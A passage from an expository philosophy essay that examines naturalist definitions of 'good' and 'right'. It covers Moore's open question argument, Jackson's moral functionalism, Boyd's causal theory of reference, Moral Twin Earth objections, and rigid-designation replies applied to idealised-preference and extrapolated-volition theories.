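Pigden accepts that a correct definition might not be obvious, but thinks a weaker version of Moore's argument survives. If some competent speakers are convinced that a thing could be N without being good, this is evidence, though not proof, that 'good' doesn't mean N.

Pigden tests Lewis's definition with the King of Brobdingnag, the giant in *Gulliver's Travels* who decides that Gulliver's people are odious vermin. The king could consistently add that whatever even the best of these creatures desire to desire is probably bad. Lewis thought such doubts would disappear once somebody tried to name something specific that is bad but that people would value in ideal conditions.

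Pigden gives an example, with details taken from science fiction, in which aliens watch human beings spread through the galaxy, ruining every planet they reach, and conclude that it would be better if humanity died out. The aliens may be wrong, but they don't contradict themselves. Yet even under ideal conditions, people would presumably go on wanting humanity to survive, and wanting to want it. So something could conceivably be good without being what people would ideally desire to desire.

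This example counts most against theories on which the idealised people keep their attachments. Firth's observer gives no special weight to any particular person or thing, and might side with the aliens. Smith's definition requires agreement among all fully rational creatures, which could include the aliens. The individual version of extrapolated volition is more vulnerable because it relies on one person's values. On this version, if Marco's extrapolated volition approved of arson, he would speak truly in calling it right, but many competent speakers will find it easy to imagine that he would be wrong.

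### How much do failed definitions prove?

Pigden's argument applies to one definition at a time. Moore considered only a few definitions and concluded that none could ever succeed. Stephen Finlay, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thinks this was much too quick. If 'good' has a correct analysis, it presumably has only one, and the endless supply of other possible analyses are all wrong. So a long list of failures is exactly what we should expect if 'good' does have an analysis. (Finlay's own proposal is, roughly, that good things promote some end, and that the context makes clear which end the speaker has in mind.)

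Finlay is right that no number of failed analyses could refute the claim that 'good' has an analysis, but they could still count against it. If you are searching the house for your keys, most places you look will not have them, because they can be in only one place. But if you have checked the likely places, such as your coat, your bag and the hook by the door, you should start to wonder whether the keys are in the house at all.

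Philosophers have tested many of the most promising definitions, including those in terms of pleasure and desire. People who reject these definitions often object to all of them for the same reason, that describing a thing is different from calling it good. This counts in Moore's favour, but most of the definitions have been short. If the correct one is long and complicated, philosophers may have been testing the wrong kind of definition.

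### Moral functionalism

Moral functionalists think no short definition of 'good' will work. They define all the moral words together, by their connections with one another and with everything else. Moral functionalism is the most developed attempt at an analytic reduction.

Jackson and Pettit, in *Moral Functionalism*, say that a theory about words for mental states inspired their view. According to that theory, 'pain' means roughly the state that tends to be caused by injury and to make people wince and want it to stop. People can know this much about pain without knowing anything about nerves. Similarly, Jackson and Pettit think that an act is right if and only if it has the property that plays the role folk morality associates with 'right'. Folk morality is the network of ordinary moral opinions and principles that people use when they discuss what to do.

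Jackson's method is easiest to see with 'water'. We begin with platitudes, things that speakers take for granted, such as that water fills the rivers and falls from the sky as rain. Replacing 'water' with a variable gives 'X fills the rivers and falls from the sky as rain', which describes a role. We then investigate empirically what fills that role, and find that it is H2O.

Moral words are harder to define, because platitudes about one of them usually contain others. If we replaced only 'right', the description of its role would still contain 'good', which also needs a definition. Jackson therefore replaces all the moral words at once.

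Suppose folk morality consisted of just three platitudes, with two moral words between them:

1. Right acts usually have good consequences.
2. Other things being equal, it is good when someone is happy.
3. It is never right to kill someone for fun.

Let R and G be variables that stand for properties, and put them in place of 'right' and 'good':

1. Acts with R usually have consequences with G.
2. Other things being equal, someone's being happy has G.
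3. Killing someone for fun never has R.

No moral words are left. We can now join the three lines together and add that something fits them. The result is called a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey:

*There are properties R and G such that acts with R usually have consequences with G, and, other things being equal, someone's being happy has G, and killing someone for fun never has R.*

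If T(R, G) is short for the three conditions, this is ∃R ∃G T(R, G), where '∃' means 'there is'. Jackson also requires that only one pair of properties fits. In symbols, where '∀' means 'for all', this stronger sentence is:

∃R ∃G [T(R, G) ∧ ∀R′ ∀G′ (T(R′, G′) → (R′ = R ∧ G′ = G))]

It means that some pair fits, and that any pair that fits is that same pair. The definitions follow from it:

*An act is right if and only if it has the first property in the only pair that fits T. A thing is good if and only if it has the second.*

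With three platitudes, far too many pairs of properties would fit. For example, R could be the property of being an act of thanking someone, and G the property of involving someone's happiness. Each further platitude rules out more pairs, and Jackson needs the complete network to leave only one. Suikkanen compares a moral word to a symbol on a map, which picks out a place by its relations to all the other places. Someone who has mastered the network knows what 'right' means, but may still have to investigate which property it names.

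### Mature folk morality

People's present moral opinions would be a poor source of platitudes, because people disagree with one another and often with themselves. Someone might believe that lying is always wrong, and also that it would be right to lie to a murderer about where a friend is hiding. Jackson therefore relies on *mature* folk morality, the network that people would arrive at if they removed such inconsistencies and talked through their disagreements until they had settled them. (Critics doubt that anyone can explain 'mature' without moral words, and that the discussion would end in agreement.)

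This lets Jackson explain why Moore's questions seem open. Someone who asks, "This is pleasant, but is it good?" is in effect asking whether 'pleasure is good' will be part of mature folk morality, and nobody knows that yet because folk morality is still being debated.

But Moore could change the question to "This has the property that fills the 'good' role in mature folk morality, but is it good?" Uncertainty about how the discussion will end can't explain why *this* question seems worth asking, because the person asking it takes the outcome for granted. Jackson must then reply that a correct analysis can be hard to recognise. That reply is more convincing for moral functionalism than for hedonism, because an analysis with very many clauses would be hard to recognise even for someone who relied on all of them.

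### The permutation problem

In his 1994 book, Smith raised a problem for network definitions and illustrated it with colours. Suppose we arrange red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple in a circle and try to define the colour words together. The platitudes might be that each colour lies between its two neighbours, and that red things look red to normal people in normal light, orange things look orange, and so on.

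If we replace the colour words with variables, we are left with a description of six properties arranged in a circle, where things with each property look to normal people in normal light as if they have it. If we then shift every name one place round the circle, so that 'red' names orange, 'orange' names yellow, and 'purple' names red, the description fits just as well, so it can't determine which colour 'red' names. Philosophers call this the permutation problem, because we can permute the names without making any of the platitudes false.

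The same thing can happen with moral words. It seems a platitude that an act is required if and only if it is wrong not to do it. If we swap 'required' and 'wrong', we get the equally true claim that an act is wrong if and only if it is required not to do it. We couldn't use a network consisting only of such principles to distinguish required acts from wrong ones.

A moral functionalist can reply that the network also connects moral words with things we can describe in non-moral terms. For example, killing for fun is wrong and not required, and people tend to do what they judge required and avoid what they judge wrong. Such platitudes break the symmetry, just as 'ripe tomatoes are red' would fix the names on the colour circle.

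However, someone who had never heard of tomatoes could know what 'red' means, so 'ripe tomatoes are red' doesn't look like part of the word's meaning. The more particular claims about right and wrong a functionalist needs to pick out a single property, the harder it is to believe that all of them are part of the meanings of the words.

Firth's analysis avoids this problem. He links 'right' to approval and would link 'wrong' to disapproval. He thought these were different psychological states that we can tell apart without using moral words.

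### Are the platitudes true by definition?

Nick Zangwill doubts that the platitudes of mature folk morality are conceptual truths. Suppose they include the claim that it is wrong to eat animals, and a farmer who has listened carefully to all the arguments still denies it. If the claim were true because of what 'wrong' means, the farmer would be confused about the word, like someone who thinks some vixens are male. But the farmer seems to understand everyone else perfectly well and to disagree with them about morality.

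A moral functionalist can answer that no single platitude has to be true by definition. On this view, the only analytic claim is that 'wrong' names whatever property fits the whole mature network, or fits it well enough. The farmer could then deny one claim in the network and still be talking about the same property as everyone else. This answer is less helpful with someone who rejects most of the network and thinks everyone's mature opinions are badly mistaken, since such a dissenter doesn't seem confused about the word either.

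Another critic, Lane, doubts that people could know the platitudes a priori. Mature folk morality would depend on observation as well as on reflection and discussion. For example, someone might decide that it is wrong to boil lobsters alive after reading evidence that lobsters feel pain.

A functionalist could try to separate the two parts, so that 'it is wrong to cause pain for no good reason' belongs to the network and 'lobsters feel pain' is a discovery about what the network applies to. This works for the lobster example, but experience can also change which principles people accept. Someone who has nursed a dying parent may come to a different view of euthanasia without being able to name any fact they have learned. If mature folk morality includes principles reached in this way, it is hard to see how people could have found them by reflecting on the meaning of 'wrong'.

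### How extrapolated volition compares

Jackson and Yudkowsky both start from people's current moral views and imagine improving them, partly through argument. Both think the outcome determines what moral words name, so people who have not reached it can be wrong about morality.

But Jackson's theory is about words that a community shares. One of his platitudes is that if one person says an act is right and another says it isn't, at most one of them is correct. The individual version of extrapolated volition violates this platitude, because Marco and his neighbour could disagree about the fire and both be correct. If the platitude remains part of mature folk morality, a moral functionalist should deny that 'right' names whatever the speaker's own extrapolated volition favours.

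The improved views also have different functions in the two theories. For Jackson, they specify a role, and the property that fills it need not involve anybody's opinions or wants. Rightness might turn out to be the property of maximising happiness, for example, or it might turn out that no property fills the role. In Yudkowsky's theory, an act is right if it meets the standard that the extrapolation itself produces, so there is no separate search for a property that fits.

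Jackson's theory is an analytic reduction because reflection is supposed to tell people what role rightness plays, even though they would have to investigate the world to find out which property fills that role. Extrapolated volition looks like an analytic reduction by the same test, since, according to Arbital, the meaning of talk about what we should do implies a link between what is right and the speaker's actual state of mind.

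Arbital calls the theory more synthetic than analytic because of how we could learn the result of the extrapolation. But whether the reduction is analytic depends on how we know that 'right' names that result.

Arbital also says that people don't start out explicitly committed to any theory of what rightness is. If Yudkowsky's rescue of the notion changes what people mean by 'right', extrapolated volition is closer to Railton's reforming definitions than to Jackson's analysis. Yudkowsky could then accept step 3 of Moore's argument, as Railton can, but he would have to give up the claim that the link between rightness and extrapolation is part of what 'right' already means.

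## Could 'good' name a natural property as 'water' names H2O?

Goodness could be a natural property even if nobody can define 'good'. Chemists discovered that water is H2O by experiment, not by reflecting on the word 'water'. If 'good' works in the same way, goodness might turn out to be what people would want under improved conditions, although nobody could learn this from the meaning of the word.

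### Twin Earth

In a 1973 paper, Hilary Putnam used a thought experiment to show how a word can name a substance whose nature its users don't know. He imagined Twin Earth, a distant planet almost exactly like ours. Its inhabitants appear to speak English, and they call the clear liquid in their rivers 'water'. But that liquid is XYZ, Putnam's abbreviation for a chemical composition different from H2O.

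Putnam imagined visitors from Earth to Twin Earth who at first suppose that 'water' means the same on both planets. *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (Dowell 2014) recounts that when they discover what the liquid is, they report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ, rather than concluding that they have found a second kind of water.

Putnam's explanation was that when we point at a glass and call its contents 'water', we presuppose that this is the same liquid as most of the stuff that people around us call 'water'. What the word names therefore depends on what is actually in the local rivers. Putnam thought this was already so in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, and an Earthling and their twin could have had exactly the same ideas about the liquid. (He also took 'water' to be a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing in every possible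 situation we describe with it.)

### How a property could regulate the use of 'good'

Richard Boyd extended this idea to moral words in 1988. Roughly, he held that a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. The property then *regulates* the use of the word. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, quote Boyd's examples of such mechanisms: people can recognise the property fairly accurately, at least in easy cases; they pass on beliefs that are roughly true of it; and they defer to those who know more about it.

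Boyd said little about which property regulates 'good'. David Brink, who held a similar view, suggested that good things are those that help human beings survive and flourish, by meeting their needs and wants and letting them use their distinctively human capacities. Suppose people in a society think it is good for eight-year-olds to work in mines. They see the children fall ill and grow up unable to read, some people complain, and after a few generations most people think differently. If changes like this are common, what people call 'good' will gradually come to match what helps people flourish, even if nobody has defined 'good' in terms of flourishing.

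Nicholas Sturgeon gave a historical example of a moral property with effects of this kind. He argued that the oppressiveness of slavery helps explain why the anti-slavery movement grew in the United States between the Revolutionary War and the Civil War.

Boyd's account avoids Moore's open question argument, because Moore assumed that words with different meanings name different properties. Someone in 1750 who was told that a liquid was H2O could sensibly have asked whether it was water. Similarly, someone who knows that something promotes flourishing could sensibly ask whether it is good, even if being good and promoting flourishing are the same property. *Moral Non-Naturalism*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Michael Ridge revised in 2025, says that applying this theory of reference to moral words is more controversial than applying it to 'water', but that a defender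 of Moore needs some reason to reject the comparison.

The account also promises to explain moral disagreement. Two physicists with very different theories of the electron can still argue about the same particles, because those particles regulate how both use the word. If one property regulates everyone's use of 'right', a utilitarian and a Kantian are arguing about the same thing, and at least one of them is mistaken.

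### Discovering what a word names, or giving it a new use

Brandt and Railton offered reforming definitions. These resemble astronomers' 2006 decision to define 'planet' in a way that excluded Pluto, rather than the discovery that water is H2O. The new definition of 'planet' might be useful or awkward, but no measurement of Pluto could have shown it to be false.

If goodness is the property of being what a fully informed person would want, and this is a discovery like the discovery that water is H2O, then people were already using 'good' for that property before they had heard of the theory. Medieval farmers who called a harvest good were right or wrong by this standard, just as they were talking about H2O when they talked about water. Someone who proposes the definition as a reform doesn't have to believe this, and can accept that earlier speakers used 'good' for several things at once or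 for nothing definite.

This makes reforming definitions much easier to defend, but the reformer is then answering a different question. If you ask whether revenge is good and I reply with a new definition of 'good', you can accept my definition and still want an answer to your question. The reformer has to show that the new use does enough of what people wanted from the old one.

### Could informed wants regulate the use of 'good'?

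To treat the identity of goodness with a natural property as a discovery, an idealised-preference theorist needs the right causal connections between that property and people's use of "good". Suppose that something is good for a person if a fully informed version of that person would want them to want it. Fully informed people don't exist, so their wants can't affect how anybody uses the word. The facts that the fully informed version would rely on must regulate that use instead, as in Railton's theory.

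Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, felt better after drinking 7-Up and came to want clear drinks whenever he was ill abroad. If he tells other travellers that clear drinks are good for them, and they try the drinks and pass on the advice, then a fact about dehydration has influenced how a group of people uses 'good'.

Clear drinks also make travellers healthier and more comfortable, so Lonnie's story fits equally well with the idea that health or comfort regulates the use of 'good'. To tell whether informed wants regulate it instead, we would need cases in which they conflict with health or comfort. A mountaineer who knows all about the frostbite, the cost and the chance of dying may still want to climb. If people call the climb good for her more readily the better they understand her and the risks, that is some evidence that informed wants, rather than health, regulate the use of 'good'.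 The evidence would be stronger if the same thing happened in societies that had little contact with one another.

Moral words are harder to test because other forces also influence how people use them. Landowners may teach their tenants that obedience is right, and the tenants may believe it for centuries. An idealised-preference theorist has to show that, despite such pressures, people's judgments of what is right tend to move towards what informed, impartial people would approve of. Historians could look at what happened to moral opinion when information spread but the balance of power stayed the same, and psychologists could test whether giving people information moves their moral judgments in the predicted direction.

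Even very good evidence of this kind would not settle whether 'good' names what informed people want. For a long time the height of mercury in glass tubes strongly influenced what people said about temperature, but 'temperature' never meant the height of the mercury. People used the mercury to measure something else. If our use of 'good' closely followed what informed people want, we might likewise be treating their wants as a sign of goodness.

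Sayre-McCord's *Good on Twin Earth* (1997) suggests that the kinds that regulate moral beliefs are those that matter normatively, whether or not scientists need them to explain anything. If this is right, causal evidence alone cannot show that 'good' names what informed people would want. That would also require a partly moral argument that being wanted by informed people matters normatively.

### Moral Twin Earth

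Horgan and Timmons first published their main objection to Boyd in the early 1990s. It adapts Putnam's story to moral words, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose Boyd is right, and the property that regulates the use of 'right' on Earth is one that a consequentialist theory describes, such as producing the most happiness overall.
2. Moral Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth. Its people also have words that sound like 'right' and 'wrong', and they use them to evaluate actions, people and institutions, just as we do.
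3. A different property regulates the use of 'right' on Moral Twin Earth. It is one that a deontological theory describes, on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best results.
4. If Boyd's theory is correct, 'right' therefore names one property on Earth and another on Moral Twin Earth, as 'water' does on Putnam's two planets.
5. So if an Earthling says that it is right to kill one person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says that it is not, they don't contradict each other.
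6. But they plainly seem to be disagreeing about what is right.
7. So Boyd's theory is probably false of moral words.

In Putnam's Twin Earth case, an argument about whether 'water' contains hydrogen would stop as soon as both sides learned about XYZ, but learning what regulates the use of 'right' on each planet wouldn't seem to settle whether to kill one person to save five.

Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, notes that the Moral Twin Earth case causes problems for various naturalist theories. Horgan and Timmons's 1996 version comes particularly close to idealised-preference theories. They suppose that all humans would agree on one moral theory, and all Martians on another, if they brought their beliefs into perfect reflective equilibrium. They combine Boyd's theory of reference with Brink's view that the moral theory people would reach in this way reveals what moral properties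 are. The combined view implies that human and Martian moral words can't be translated into each other. Yet if the two species met and began to trade and live together, surely they would translate each other's moral words and argue about morality.

Horgan and Timmons call the combined view 'chauvinistic', because it makes one group's moral standards part of the meaning of its moral words. They also doubt that human beings would all agree. Putnam once described a colleague, Robert Nozick, who thought government welfare spending was morally wrong because it violated property rights. Putnam thought this premise had little support. Both were well informed and had thought hard about the question, and it seems unlikely that more reflection would have led them to agree. If that's right, the combined view implies that they weren't really disagreeing about welfare.

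### The dilemma for moral functionalism

Horgan and Timmons also use the Martians against moral functionalism. Their immediate target is a suggestion Railton explored in 1993, that we write a 'job description' for a normative word, remove the normative terms from it as in a Ramsey sentence, and let the word name whatever property does the job.

Horgan and Timmons think the functionalist has to accept one of two problems. If the job description of a moral word includes the whole moral theory that human beings would end up with, human and Martian words have different job descriptions, so the two species again fail to disagree. If it includes only platitudes that everyone accepts, such as that right acts have something to do with human flourishing, far too many properties will fit it.

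A functionalist about 'pain' doesn't face the same choice. A Martian with silicon instead of nerves could have a state that injury causes and that makes it wince. Common sense about pain is detailed enough for us to say that the Martian is in pain. Common sense about rightness may not be detailed enough, because people argue about the details.

Jackson's mature folk morality contains more than today's platitudes, so it risks chauvinism if 'folk' means only human beings. Jackson could include the Martians among the folk, but then he would have to hope that humans and Martians would eventually agree.

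### Two islands

Suppose the people of two islands have never met. Even if they all knew the facts and had thought about it for years, everyone on the northern island would want a swindler's children exiled with the swindler, while everyone on the southern island would want the children left alone. When sailors from the two islands meet, a northerner says that it is right to exile the children, and a southerner says that it isn't.

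If 'right' names what the speaker's own community would want under ideal conditions, what both sailors say is true. Yet the southerner seems to be denying exactly what the northerner said. This is the same problem as in Moral Twin Earth, with idealised preferences in place of moral theories.

Treating the link between rightness and informed wants as a synthetic discovery answers Moore, but it doesn't explain how the two sailors could contradict each other. Horgan and Timmons distinguish two ways in which people can appear to contradict each other without doing so. If people in two countries argue about whether "the national president" is a crook, they use the phrase with the same general meaning, but each is talking about a different president. With 'water' on Putnam's two planets, the meanings themselves differ. The individual version of extrapolated volition could work in either way. 'Right'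 might mean 'what my way of deciding would lead to', as 'the national president' means the president of the speaker's country, or it might name a particular standard, as 'water' names a particular liquid. The two sailors don't contradict each other in either case.

Railton's, Firth's and Smith's definitions of rightness do better because they don't refer to the speaker's community. On these definitions, both sailors make claims about the same people's attitudes.

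### How much are these intuitions worth?

Dowell argues that our reactions to Moral Twin Earth are no evidence of what moral words mean. In Putnam's story, we decide whether our own word 'water' applies to XYZ. Many philosophers think that anyone who understands a word has some implicit knowledge of what it applies to, so competent speakers might have some authority on this kind of question. In the moral case, we have to judge whether a word in a language nobody speaks means the same as one of ours. Someone can use the word 'elm' well without knowing how similar a foreign word's use would have to be for it to mean 'elm'.

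Dowell supports this with facts about how children learn words. The average child has learned about 60,000 words by the end of high school, many from a single encounter, and moral words are among those learned early. Learning to use 'wrong' seems unlikely to give a small child the skills of a linguist translating an unknown language.

Horgan and Timmons compare intuitions about meaning with a native speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical, which is fallible but often very good evidence. Dowell argues that native speakers earn this trust with their own language. This seems a good reason to give our reactions to Moral Twin Earth less weight, though perhaps not to ignore them, since travellers and immigrants often manage to work out what foreigners mean by their moral words.

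A different kind of case avoids Dowell's objection. In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu (2018) imagines that you are in hospital after a spaceship crash, considering whether it is right to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing others. It seems clearly wrong. Then a nurse tells you that you come from a planet where total happiness regulates moral concepts, so the crash must have damaged your moral judgment. The question is whether it follows that pushing him is right.

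It would be strange if a report about where your spaceship came from could settle this. Here you are using your own word, not interpreting a foreign language, so the question is much more like Putnam's. The case also works against idealised-preference theories. If the nurse tells a patient that people on their home planet would, after full reflection, approve of pushing the man, the patient can still wonder whether pushing him is right.

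### Experiments on disagreement

Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, tested whether people think that a moral disagreement requires somebody to be mistaken. In their story, Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. Sam says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and Jim says that he did. Depending on the version, Sam was from Jim's own culture, from a tribe in the Amazon, or an extraterrestrial. In one experiment, with 248 participants, some were asked whether it was appropriate for Jim to say "No". In another, with 521, some were asked directly whether the speakers disagreed. In both, other participants judged whether at least one speaker must be incorrect. The table gives participants' average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

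| Jim's opponent | Appropriate to say "No" | One must be incorrect | They disagree | One must be incorrect (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same culture | 5.6 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Amazonian tribe | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Extraterrestrial | 5.4 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

People were almost as willing to see a disagreement with an extraterrestrial as with someone from Jim's own culture, but they were much less sure that one side had to be wrong. In a third experiment, with 299 participants, the gap appeared again for the stabbing (5.1 against 3.7), but there was no significant gap when an extraterrestrial claimed that Napoleon went into battle in a helicopter (5.6 against 5.2).

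Khoo and Knobe suggest that people disagree when they make conflicting proposals about what everyone in the conversation should accept. If I say "Let's get a coffee" and you say "No, let's get a beer", we disagree, although neither of us has said anything false. Moral disagreements might sometimes be like this. If so, the apparent disagreement between Earthlings and Twin Earthlings would not show that their words name the same property.

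These experiments did not test Moral Twin Earth itself, because nobody told the participants what regulated the extraterrestrials' use of 'wrong'. The averages for extraterrestrials are also close to the middle of the scale, so participants had no strong shared view about whether both speakers could be right. Bush and Moss argue in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* that most participants in such studies don't interpret the questions as the researchers intend.

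Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion without experiments. Copp argued in 2000 that a naturalist theory of moral words can accommodate our reactions to Moral Twin Earth. Elliott and Isserow argue that disagreement between communities creates no special difficulty for analytic naturalists, since people can genuinely disagree even when they mean different things by their words.

This reply makes it less of a problem if the two sailors use 'right' for different properties. But Boyd wanted there to be a fact that both sides are arguing about, as well as an explanation of why they argue. If the sailors disagree only in the way people disagree about coffee and beer, neither has to be mistaken about the children.

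### Could both planets name the same property?

Other replies try to show that Earthlings and Twin Earthlings are talking about the same property. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (2018) argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to the objection, because it includes an epistemic constraint on reference. This constraint is part of Boyd's definition, which requires that people's claims tend to become approximately true of the property, so it isn't enough for the property to cause them to use the word.

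Horgan and Timmons therefore can't simply stipulate that different properties regulate the two words. They also have to suppose that Twin Earthlings, who reason about morality much as we do, tend to approach the truth about a different property. A defender of Boyd can ask why. If it is because Twin Earthlings are making a mistake, their word may name the same property as ours. If it is because their whole practice has a different aim, it is less obvious that they are talking about what is right.

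Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson appealed in 2016 to reference magnetism, an idea that comes mainly from Lewis. On this view, what a word names depends partly on how people use it and partly on which properties mark the most important divisions in the world. When a child learns the word 'raven' by pointing at several ravens, those birds also fit the description 'raven before 2050, or crow after that'. Nobody thinks 'raven' might mean this, because ravens form a real kind and this mixture doesn't. If some moral property marks a similarly important division, both planets' words could refer to it even though neither planet's usage fits it perfectly. The two peoples would then be disagreeing about the same property, and the people whose usage fits it less well would be making more mistakes.

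It is hard to say why a moral property would be special. Electric charge plausibly marks an important division because so much of physics depends on it, but rightness has no comparable role in any science. Magnetism also does little to help a theory that refers to the speaker's own informed wants. What northerners would want is no more special than what southerners would want, so neither property would attract the other island's word. What *all* informed people would want is a better candidate, if there is anything they would all want.

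Non-naturalists have a similar problem. Matti Eklund pointed out in 2017 that two communities could use words with the same practical role, such as guiding decisions about what to do, to refer to different non-natural properties. Ridge's article notes the analogy with Moral Twin Earth. So even if the objection succeeds against Boyd, it supports non-naturalism only if non-naturalists can explain how moral words come to refer to the right property. Expressivists avoid the problem more easily, because they can say that the northerner and the southerner have conflicting attitudes or plans. Horgan and Timmons themselves favour a view that does without moral properties.

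### Are goodness and informed wants too different to be one thing?

Many non-naturalists have a simpler objection, which is that normative facts, such as the fact that you have a reason to help someone, are "just too different" from natural facts to be the same facts. The phrase is David Enoch's, and Francén and Moberger describe the objection as the main argument for the claim that genuine normativity requires non-natural properties.

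Derek Parfit's *normativity objection* is the best-known version. Parfit thought that natural and normative facts belong to different categories, so identifying them is like claiming that a river is a sonnet. He accepted that scientists discover surprising identities, but he thought the ordinary concept of heat had left a gap for them to fill, since people thought of heat as whatever melts ice and burns skin. The energy of molecules could fill this gap, but nobody could have discovered that heat was a medieval king. Parfit thought our concept of a reason rules out natural facts just as firmly.

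Parfit also had a *triviality objection*, which Tanyi uses in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons* (2026) against Marko Jurjako's recent idealised-preference theory of reasons. On this theory, a fact is a reason for you to do something if and only if you would be disposed to do it because of that fact if you were rational. Suppose you are standing on a railway line and a train is coming. If you were rational, this would make you jump off the tracks, so you conclude that you have a reason to jump. This conclusion seems informative, but if having a reason just *is* being disposed to jump when rational, it only repeats what you already knew.

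Naturalists usually reply that these objections confuse concepts with properties, a reply Tanyi finds in Schroeder and Copp. You can learn something from 'This is H2O, so it is water' even though being H2O and being water are the same property, because you may not have known that the two concepts pick out the same property. Likewise, the concept of a reason may be quite unlike the concept of what you would do if you were rational. On this view, we feel that the facts must differ too because we notice the difference between the concepts.

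Parfit replied that 'water is H2O' is informative only because it connects two properties. The stuff with the property of filling our rivers and quenching our thirst also has a certain molecular structure. To be informative in the same way, a claim about reasons would have to connect a natural property with a further, normative property. A naturalist can accept the further property but hold that it is also natural. For example, the claim might be that what we would do if we were rational also plays a certain role in how people advise each other and decide what to do. Parfit would have objected that this is only a psychological fact about people. Each side is then relying on what it already believed about whether a natural fact can be normative.

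In a 2019 paper, Laskowski tries to explain why being good seems different from being what an informed person would want, without assuming that it is different. He argues that normative concepts are hybrids, so that thinking of something as good involves an attitude such as approval as well as a belief. Thinking of it as what an informed person would want doesn't involve this attitude. When we try to believe that the two are one property, something therefore seems to be missing, and it would seem so even if they were one property. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't favour informed wants over any other candidate, because someone who thinks that goodness is pleasure can explain our resistance in the same way.

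Some naturalists avoid the triviality objection by refusing to say in other terms which natural property goodness is. Tanyi interprets Jurjako as moving in this direction by treating the concept of a reason as irreducible while leaving open that the property is natural. An idealised-preference theorist who wants a reduction can't do this, because the theory describes goodness in other terms, as what someone would want under improved conditions.

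## If our preferences changed, would different things be good?

A pill that changes what you think is right shouldn't change what is right. Suppose someone offers you a pill that would make you want to murder children in secret. You might reason that taking it wouldn't be wrong because, although you would become a murderer, murder would then be right. Arbital gives this as an example of obviously bad reasoning.

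*Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation* (2020) uses the example of slavery, which would remain immoral even if everyone came to accept it. An idealised-preference theorist can agree, because what people would want if they were well informed may differ greatly from what they now accept. The same reasoning covers a pill that made you want to commit murder, if its effects would wear off once you thought carefully about your victims. But a stronger pill might change you so deeply that you would still want to commit murder if you knew every fact, had heard every argument and understood yourself completely.

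The strong pill is a problem for what we can call a plain dispositional theory. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, describes the general form of such theories, which identify a property with a disposition to produce certain responses in certain beings. For wrongness, this gives roughly:

*x is wrong if and only if any being of a certain kind would disapprove of x under certain conditions.*

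If "good" is defined by the preferences of humans, and everyone took a pill that left nobody disposed to disapprove of murder under any conditions, murder would stop being wrong. Similarly, a government that couldn't afford to end child labour could make it acceptable by adding a drug to the water supply that had the same effect on people's attitudes to child labour.

Only some idealised-preference theories have this problem. If a pill made you love opera, and you would go on loving it with full information, it seems fine to say that opera would now be good for you, so the problem doesn't arise for Brandt's and Railton's accounts of personal good. In Smith's theory, what is desirable depends on what all possible rational beings would want, and no pill could change that. Lewis's and Yudkowsky's theories are most at risk because they refer to the dispositions of the speaker or of people like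 the speaker.

### Fixing what a word refers to

The usual remedy relies on the distinction in the philosophy of language between rigid and non-rigid designators. 'Eight' and 'the number of planets' pick out the same number. But if the solar system had contained one more planet, the number of planets would have been nine, while eight would still have been eight. So 'eight' is a rigid designator, as Putnam took 'water' to be, and 'the number of planets' is not.

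Something changeable can fix what a rigid designator refers to. Until 1960, a metal bar kept near Paris defined the metre. If the bar had been slightly longer when scientists adopted it, people would have used the word 'metre' for a slightly greater length, but the Eiffel Tower would have been just as tall. When we describe this imaginary history, we still use our own metre, so we say the bar would have been slightly longer than one metre. Saul Kripke, who introduced the term 'rigid designator', used the bar to show that what fixes a word's reference need not be what the word refers to.

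In the moral version of this idea, your present way of deciding, suitably extended, plays the role of the bar. What it leads to, which might include friendship, fairness and the safety of children, corresponds to the length. 'Right' refers to this content, not to the fact that you would want it. Arbital describes rightness as a "logical constant" that is fixed for each person at a particular moment.

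When you imagine your life after the pill, you still use the word 'right' with its present reference. You can therefore truly say that murder would be wrong even if you wanted to commit it.

This also gives a more believable account of why murder is wrong: it is wrong because of what it does to the victim. Your preferences only explain why your word 'wrong' applies to acts like murder. They don't make murder wrong, just as the metre bar near Paris never made the Eiffel Tower tall.

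You have a reason to refuse the murder pill even without this theory of reference. You now want children to live, which is different from wanting to satisfy whatever desires you may have tomorrow. If a child is ill, a drug that stops the parents caring about the illness is no substitute for one that cures the child. A plain dispositional theorist can accept all this, but must still say that murder would be right once everyone had taken the pill.

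### Yudkowsky and the word 'rigid'

Yudkowsky discusses rigid designation in his essay *By Which It May Be Judged*. In its main example, three people find a pie at the same moment in a place nobody owns. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks each person should get a third, and Xannon thinks the fair division gives equal weight to everybody's opinion about what is fair.

Yudkowsky agrees with Yancy. He thinks that in such a simple case, fairness just is the procedure of dividing by the number of people. Xannon's proposal is circular, because opinions about what is fair have to be opinions about something. Similarly, defining numbers as whatever anyone thinks is a number would seem sensible only to people who already had numbers in mind.

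Several philosophers had told Yudkowsky that this was a theory of rigid designation. He disagreed, arguing that words have no built-in power to refer. Someone who thinks of geometry on hearing the sound 'numbers' is connecting the sound with a different subject, not making a mistake. He added that he cares about fairness, not about the word 'fair'.

A philosopher who comments online as tristanhaze replied that this misread the term "rigid", which applies to an expression as people use it in a particular language. Nobody thinks that a sound is rigid by itself, since speakers of another language can use the same sound for something else. "George Washington" can be rigid in English even though people in another country might have given that name to a different man.

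The correction is right, and Yudkowsky's own examples fit the standard meaning of 'rigid' very well. One is about the pleasure he gets from an elegant mathematical proof. He says that if someone rewired his brain so that he had this feeling whenever a proof contained a lot of vowels, this wouldn't make such proofs elegant, and the feeling would now be about something else. Likewise, the pill wouldn't change what is right, but it would change what your feeling of rightness was about.

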